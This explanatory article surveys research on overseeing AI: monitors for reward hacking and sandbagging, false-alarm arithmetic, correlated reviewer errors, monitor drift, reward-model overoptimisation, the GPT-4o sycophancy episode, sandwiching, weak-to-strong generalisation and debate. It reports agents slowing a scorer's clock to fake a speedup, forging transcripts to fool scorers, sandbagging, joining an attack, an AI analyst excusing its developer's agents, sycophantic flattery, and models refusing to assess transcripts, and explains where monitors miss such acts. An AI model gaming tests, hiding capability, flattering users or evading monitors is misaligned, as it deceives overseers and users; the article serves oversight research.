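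The tests cover two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a task or its surroundings in an unintended way, usually to get a better score. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example so that a test understates what a model can do. In one case of reward hacking, an agent asked to speed up a program slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000, so the program only appeared to finish sooner. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript of this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

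METR asked each monitor for such a score and chose the cut-off that would flag 5% of harmless transcripts, about as many false alarms as its staff could review during an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the best results at a false alarm rate of 5%.

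| | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking caught | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging caught | 78% | About 80% |

Reward hacking seems to have become easier to catch, but MALT has only 103 natural examples of it, so the true detection rate behind the 2025 result could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The examples may also be easier to catch than average, because METR found them partly by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores, which would miss reward hacks that left neither.

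The lack of progress on sandbagging is probably due more to the evidence than to the monitors. Cheating requires an agent to do something, which usually leaves a trace in its code, but an agent that holds back may produce work that looks exactly like an honest failure. METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on how well monitors caught reward hacking but made them noticeably worse at catching sandbagging. This is a drawback of withholding an agent's reasoning from its judge, as Anthropic does in auto mode.

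Even the 80% figure probably overstates how well the monitors perform. METR found no severe naturally occurring sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and then had another model remove every mention of the instructions from its reasoning. In many of the resulting transcripts, Claude openly states its intent, such as a plan to make deliberate mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Methods based only on a model's behaviour failed when the model imitated a weaker one well.

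In Hall and Thompson's pilot, two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original so that the comparison would be fair. An investigator who plans to rely on a particular model should check beforehand whether it will do the task.

### A thousand bad sessions in a million

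A 5% false alarm rate is manageable when METR evaluates one model, but much less so when a monitor reads everything a company's agents do. Suppose the monitor reads a million sessions, of which 0.1% are bad, and catches 95% of the bad ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

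Of the 50,900 flagged sessions, 950 are bad, about 1 in 54. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 8,500 hours to check them all, more than four years of full-time work. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which makes it hard to fine-tune the cut-off.

By contrast, roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face transcripts had joined the attack, so a classifier with the same error rates would be right about 96% of the time when it flagged an agent as an attacker. A monitor that works well in an investigation, where people already know that something went wrong, can therefore be almost useless for finding the first sign of trouble.

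Hall and Thompson conclude that current models cannot feasibly catch nearly every case of bad behaviour but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. When bad behaviour is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. In the example, the monitor flags 5.09% of sessions, and subtracting the expected false alarms gives the correct answer of 0.1%. If the tester assumed a false alarm rate of 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate would double to 0.2%, and at 5.1% it would fall below zero. MALT has 1,014 human-checked harmless transcripts, enough to measure a false alarm rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates of this kind therefore work much better for behaviour that occurs in 10% of sessions than in 0.1%.

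### Reviewers that miss the same cases

A second reviewer is the obvious remedy for an unreliable first one, but the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad sessions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same session 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the rate is

joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

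| Correlation | Both miss | Second reviewer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A good average can mislead, as the last column shows. A reviewer that catches 90% of all bad sessions may catch fewer than half of those the other reviewer missed, which are the only ones where it was needed.

False alarms have the same problem. Suppose a company tries to cut the 50,900 flags in the earlier example by passing each flagged session to a second monitor with the same error rates, and people see only the sessions that both monitors flag. If the monitors' errors are independent, about 3,400 sessions remain and 27% of them are bad. If both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.5, about 27,000 remain and only 3.4% are bad.

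Independence is especially doubtful when both reviewers are language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. They found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, a company that replaces both reviewers with better ones would lower each reviewer's miss rate but might lose some of the benefit of having two. The evidence comes from exam-style questions, so it doesn't establish how strongly errors correlate when models read long transcripts of agents at work.

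*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is a related problem. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. The models tested are old, and preferring one's own summary is very different from covering up for another copy of oneself. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, which they list as an open question.

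The Hugging Face investigation also can't show whether AI analysts favour agents from their own developer. GPT-5.6 Sol made excuses for such agents, but nearly all the agents in the transcripts came from its developer, so there was no comparison group. It may be just as lenient with other developers' agents. METR saw no difference in how well its monitors detected sandbagging when it told them which model had produced a transcript. That is weak evidence against favouritism, because all the sandbagging transcripts came from one model and a monitor might recognise a related model's work without being told. A better test would have models from two developers judge agents from both, with human labels as the standard.

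Human reviewers may make different mistakes from a model, so they can be valuable even when they are slower and less consistent. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that engaged in sabotage. The automated auditor identified only one, but a person who read some of the transcripts it had scored as most concerning supplied the evidence needed to catch the other two. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, however, people added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. Three models are too few to show why the results differed, but the person in the audit read a short selection of suspicious transcripts, while the testers in the permission experiment faced mostly routine prompts.

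### Monitors calibrated to the previous model

A monitor's error rates can also change suddenly when the agent changes. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. They used methods from other safety-critical industries to find hazards in how people, software and rules interact, including hazards that arise when every part works as designed. One hazard they identify is the *model swap discontinuity*. When the company upgrades its agent, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitor's instructions and alert thresholds still suit the old agent.

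The change may be very hard to notice. Suppose the monitor in the example of a million sessions caught 95% of the old agent's bad sessions but catches only 70% of the new agent's, perhaps because the new agent explains less of what it does. The number of missed bad sessions rises from 50 to 300, but the number of flags falls only from 50,900 to 50,650, or about half a percent. The company would learn of the problem only from a new validation sample or from the damage done in the missed sessions.

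Gradual changes can weaken a monitor too. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that deletes monitoring rules which have never caught anything real, grants more exceptions to its permissions, and keeps the same number of reviewers while its agents produce more code. Each decision is sensible alone, but all of them reduce the margin of safety. Deleting rules is particularly risky for rare events, because a good rule against something that happens once in five years will look useless for most of that time.

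The monitor's warning may also come too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week. Half an hour is short compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but a reviewer can approve a code change in less time than that. The reviewer then decides without the monitor's warning and relies more on the agent's account of its work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that in this situation even careful reviewers tend to confirm what the agent says it did, much as GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the account given in the transcripts.

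These hazards are plausible, but the study doesn't show how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company from public documents, which describe how oversight is meant to work, and used language models to help identify candidate hazards. Their method for studying gradual changes also assumes nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

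They propose that a company should detect when a new model has outgrown its safeguards, and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover. This is hard to detect because, on the day a company deploys a new agent, it has few or no real examples of that agent misbehaving. MALT's 103 natural cases of reward hacking come from a collection that spans 21 models, an average of about five per model, far too few to measure a monitor's miss rate for any of them. The company can instruct the new agent to misbehave and test the monitor on the results, as METR did for sandbagging, but an agent that misbehaves on request may be easier to catch than one that does so unprompted.

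## Reward models in place of human raters

A monitor can lose accuracy when a company replaces the AI agent it monitors with another. During training, the system being judged changes thousands of times, and each change moves it towards whatever the judge scores highly. This *optimisation pressure* makes training a much harder test of a stand-in judge than grading finished work.

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a judge scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The original judge is a human rater, who can't keep up with the volume. A single experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) required scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, or more than a million in total. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 17,500 hours,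 nearly nine years of full-time work.

A *reward model* stands in for human raters. It is usually a language model adapted to return a number instead of text. People compare a limited number of answers in pairs, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It then scores everything the system writes during training.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

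P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Training the language model then means maximising

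r(x, y) − w × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so before this training began. The second term is a penalty, with weight w, for drifting towards answers that the earlier model would rarely have given. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the model has moved. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain why developers include the penalty: the reward model learned from the earlier model's answers, and the further training moves the model, the less those answers resemble what it now writes.

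### A true score that rises, peaks and falls

The standard measurement of what goes wrong comes from OpenAI. Measuring how people's approval changes as training continues would require human ratings at many points. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

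They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true (gold) score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

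The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards.

For illustration, suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.2 and the proxy score simply equals d. An average answer scores 0.

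| Answers to choose from (n) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here and corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing the best of 4, and a developer who looked only at the proxy score would not see this.

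The true score rose and fell over a larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. In the fitted curves, best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the KL divergence where it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared true scores at the same proxy score, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

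Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the larger model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence.

On single questions the pattern is much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of debris, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the sponge answer.

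The gold model is itself a stand-in for human raters. The experiment measures how far a proxy reward model drifts from the gold model, which has the same architecture. If the two models shared errors, the gap between a proxy and real people could be wider than the gap Gao and colleagues measured. They also point out that human labels can differ from what people really want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only looks right, and their experiment leaves this out.

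### What later experiments confirmed

The same pattern appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on human comparisons without fitting a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete.

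Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so once K exceeds log M, more optimisation doesn't help without more data.

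One test of the data half of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score closely followed the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and both fitted far better than a straight line. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold model.

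Because the gain grows so slowly, increasing it substantially takes far more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow in line with log M. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or on a model they trained.

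### Why a good validation result does not last

Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly except for 1 in 1,000, which has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any sound answer. A validation sample of 400 answers has a 67% chance of containing no such flaw, so the reward model will probably look perfect. But best-of-n sampling with 1,000 answers will pick a flawed one 63% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always will. Validation measures how a judge performs on typical outputs, while optimisation searches for the outputs the judge scores highest, including any it overrates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations separate a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples from the quality of a system trained on its scores.

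This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that call for different remedies.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selection picks up the judge's random errors along with real quality. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone, to use an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players, some of whom can't play. If true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

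expected true score = proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With a variance of 1 for quality and 0.25 for error, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 2.4. The shortfall grows with the proxy score, but the expected true score never falls, so this mechanism alone can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Other error distributions can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are.

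In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into cases where the judge's rule no longer holds. If the longer answers in people's comparisons were usually better, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism caused most of the decline in their experiments. Training has moved the system outside the declared population on which the judge was tested.

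In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure to reach a goal of its own. The agents that forged parts of their transcripts in July 2026 to fool an automated scorer came close to this. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do it and warned that their curves may not hold for stronger ones. More random validation won't solve the problem, because a capable agent can behave well on whatever it expects people to check.

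Manheim and Garrabrant also describe *causal* Goodhart, in which someone changes a measure without changing what it stands for. For example, a teacher might raise grades without teaching any better. A drug can similarly improve a laboratory value without helping the patient, even if nobody is trying to game the measure.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some way of behaving above another when the true goal ranks them in the opposite order.

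One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If every plan either cleans a room or leaves it alone, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a plan above one that is better for the owner.

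This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one plan is to flip a coin and clean only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another is to always clean the kitchen. The coin-flip plan averages 0.5 points on the proxy and the kitchen plan scores 0, but the owner gets an average of half a clean room from the first and a whole one from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help.

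The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a later, less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the true score lower than at the start. The fall from 0.80 to 0.53 in the table above would not yet meet that definition.

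### Fresh labels, ensembles and limits

Since a perfect proxy is out of reach, developers have to improve the one they have or optimise it less. Collecting new human comparisons as the system changes most directly addresses extremal Goodhart, because the reward model then learns from the system's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add β × d × log k to the true score. With four rounds, half of this gain would come from the second round, 29% from the third and 21% from the fourth.

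Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Fitting each new reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of reusing earlier rounds. Language models that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model each round was more robust, but it limited how far the model could develop.

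An *ensemble* of several reward models can also help, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued. A cautious version uses the lowest of their scores, so an answer has to satisfy all of them. But an ensemble can't remove errors that its members share. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), training with either an ensemble of reward models from different families or a penalty for length produced answers that a judge rated worse than those from training with no extra checks. The 2024 study of direct alignment also found that correcting for length did not cure overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

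*Rent-Seeking Language Models* suggests why such general fixes fail. Each reward model gave credit for something it couldn't verify, and the language model learned to supply it. Under one reward model it invented specific details, and under another it deflected questions. Audits with penalties improved the answers when they were frequent and mild but barely did when they were rare and severe, even at the same average penalty. For example, a penalty of 2 in half of all cases and a penalty of 50 in one case out of 50 both average 1 per case. A team with few reliable ratings should therefore spread them across training.

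The simplest remedy is to stop earlier. In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as early stopping, although this may depend on the training settings. Finding the peak requires some fresh human ratings, but the stopping point doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example, any number of answers from 16 to 1,000 keeps at least about 90% of the best true score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

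Human ratings can also mislead, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

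The ratings came from real people, but a user who clicks thumbs-up is reporting satisfaction with one answer, perhaps seconds after reading it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. More ratings of the same kind would have measured that satisfaction more precisely, but it was the wrong thing to measure.

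The update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday, two days after the release, the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

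The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update. A model that has learned to earn approval will also get good ratings in the trial. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, and OpenAI later said it was wrong to override them. It has published only an early assessment of the causes, with no measurement of how much each change contributed. The company now allows concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even if the metrics look good.

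### A separate judge for testing

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that if a judge's scores guide a change to a system, the same judge should not supply the only evidence that the change worked. This rule covers both reward models and language models that grade with a written rubric. It also applies when a team tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, because selecting by score favours prompts whose faults the judge misses, even if nobody retrains the model.

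Their example is software that writes notes of medical consultations. Suppose a note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's rubric has no item for follow-up instructions. The judge passes the note. If developers then tune the software on the judge's scores, such omissions may persist or become more common while the scores improve.

Studies that Abou Mrad and colleagues review found similar effects. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In another study, a model trained on a rubric learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and to make up the lost rubric points with extra advice. Its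 answers became less appropriate than before training. Some of this evidence comes from preprints, and neither of the two rubric-training studies in the review measured harm to patients.

The proposed test compares the new system with the one it would replace, on sealed cases that were not used in development. The assessors must not have helped to build the judge or choose the new version, and they shouldn't know which system wrote which answer or how the judge scored it. The team sets the acceptance criteria in advance. This comparison and a monitored release may be enough for a limited, low-risk change, but a risky change that is hard to reverse needs a trial in actual clinical work.

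A sealed set stops being independent once its results guide further revisions. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 400 cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 10%. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will appear to fail only about 7% of the time. If the team releases that version because of its score, it has put the sealed set under optimisation pressure too, and it needs new cases to measure the version's true failure rate.

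Even a well-run test of this kind doesn't show what a developer loses by training on a judge's labels instead of clinicians' labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose measuring that loss by training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and comparing them on clinical measures independent of the judge. They found no prospective study that had done so.

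## Weaker supervisors as a rehearsal for overseeing systems beyond human judgement

We can compare a model trained on a stand-in's labels with one trained on the original judge's labels only if the original judge can supply them. For some future AI systems, there may be no such judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No programmer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

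A person overseeing a system beyond human judgement would be less expert than the system, and nobody could tell them afterwards how often they had been wrong. Statistical methods could not correct their verdicts either, because these methods need some trustworthy labels and there would be none.

Researchers can't test oversight methods on future systems beyond human judgement, so they rehearse with an overseer who knows less than the system by a similar margin, such as a layperson overseeing a chatbot with more medical knowledge. They choose a task whose answers someone else can check. The rehearsal can mislead if the stand-in for either the future overseer or the future system is a poor one.

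### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed to *sandwich* a model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better. One of her examples is medical advice. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text, but when someone described their symptoms, it tended to reply like a random internet user. The challenge is for people without medical training to get good advice out of such a model. Doctors only grade the result at the end.

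In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts improve their method until they are convinced that it works. In the outer loop, experts grade the outcome and the researchers try another method. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first pass through the inner loop, because there would be no outer loop when overseeing a system beyond human judgement.

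In their own experiment, they simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Ten people hired through a data-labelling company answered multiple-choice questions with and without help from a chatbot. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY dataset, with a five-minute limit that didn't give them enough time to read the story.

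| Accuracy | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The chatbot's help closed 55% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. Participants got these results by cross-examining the chatbot. On the exams, they asked about each answer choice in a fresh conversation and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

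An overseer also has to know when to trust the result, and the participants did this badly. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of their 22 mistakes were therefore made at that confidence level, so sending only the doubtful questions to an expert would have left most of the errors in place.

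The experiment was also easier than the real problem in that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, which suggests that the feedback didn't help much, though they may have learned the useful methods early on.

Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each task, because they had scored 84% and 89% without help. People that good don't belong among the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment, but leaving them out makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot's help is useless.

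A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the gap would ever close fully, and gave the example of a business owner who knows no law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, the commenter argued, and an owner who is also an expert in contracts would still usually get a better one. The 2022 results fit this view, since nearly half the gap on the exam questions remained, but they come from an old chatbot and the simplest possible method, letting people talk to it.

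### A small model teaches a large one

Experiments with people are slow, and participants who turn out to be too good can spoil the design. Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, replaced the human overseer with a second model. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and used it as the weak supervisor. It labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers, which gives the strong ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

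PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. That can sound more reassuring than it is, because the student still makes twice as many mistakes as the ceiling model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student may outperform its supervisor because the supervisor doesn't need to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to direct training towards that knowledge, and flawed labels may be accurate enough to do that.

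In nearly every setting they tried, the student did beat its supervisor, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with plain training | PGR with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students, about 25% with the weakest supervisor | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
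| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | 10 to 20 points higher |

The remedy for the language questions was an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For chess, it was training a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. For preferences, it was training the student first on the text of chatbot answers, without data on which ones people liked.

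The preference task matters most for oversight, because developers use it to build reward models, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They list the difference between the language and preference results as an open question.

One problem is that students learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points. Finding that moment requires correct answers, which a real overseer would not have.

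The models in these experiments date from 2023, and later research has mostly examined when the effect holds. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduces both success and failure in a network small enough to analyse mathematically. With a supervisor that was right 85% of the time, a student with 75 labelled examples fitted every label but stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy, while one with 2,000 examples surpassed it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well the supervisor's confidence matches it. The paper also warns against training for too long on weak labels. Adding examples can therefore help even when training longer on the same examples hurts.

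Another approach is to rely on the supervisor less. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can already answer, which would let developers use weak labels only for the rest. The classifier also works on other tasks to some degree.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the most worrying follow-up for anyone hoping to extrapolate, tests supervisors on data unlike their training data. A future overseer would be in much the same position whenever a system did something new. The table gives the PGR on text classification for two pairs of models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

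| Method | Llama, 1B supervises 8B | Qwen, 0.5B supervises 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11% | 30% |
| Confidence term | 0.5% | 18% |
| Simple ensemble of three supervisors | 7% | 29% |
| RAVEN, also with three supervisors | 75% | 86% |

The confidence term, which had worked well on language questions in 2023, was worse here than no remedy. RAVEN, the paper's own method, did far better. Having three supervisors isn't enough to explain its success, since the simple ensemble also had three and did worse. The percentages exaggerate the differences, though. With Llama, the supervisor was right 68.2% of the time and the ceiling model 72.2%, so recovering 75% of the gap means a gain of three percentage points.

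### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak supervisor in these experiments works alone, although the system it supervises might be able to help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018, in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong.

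*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Quotes help a judge who can't see the text, but a future overseer might have all the text and still not understand it.

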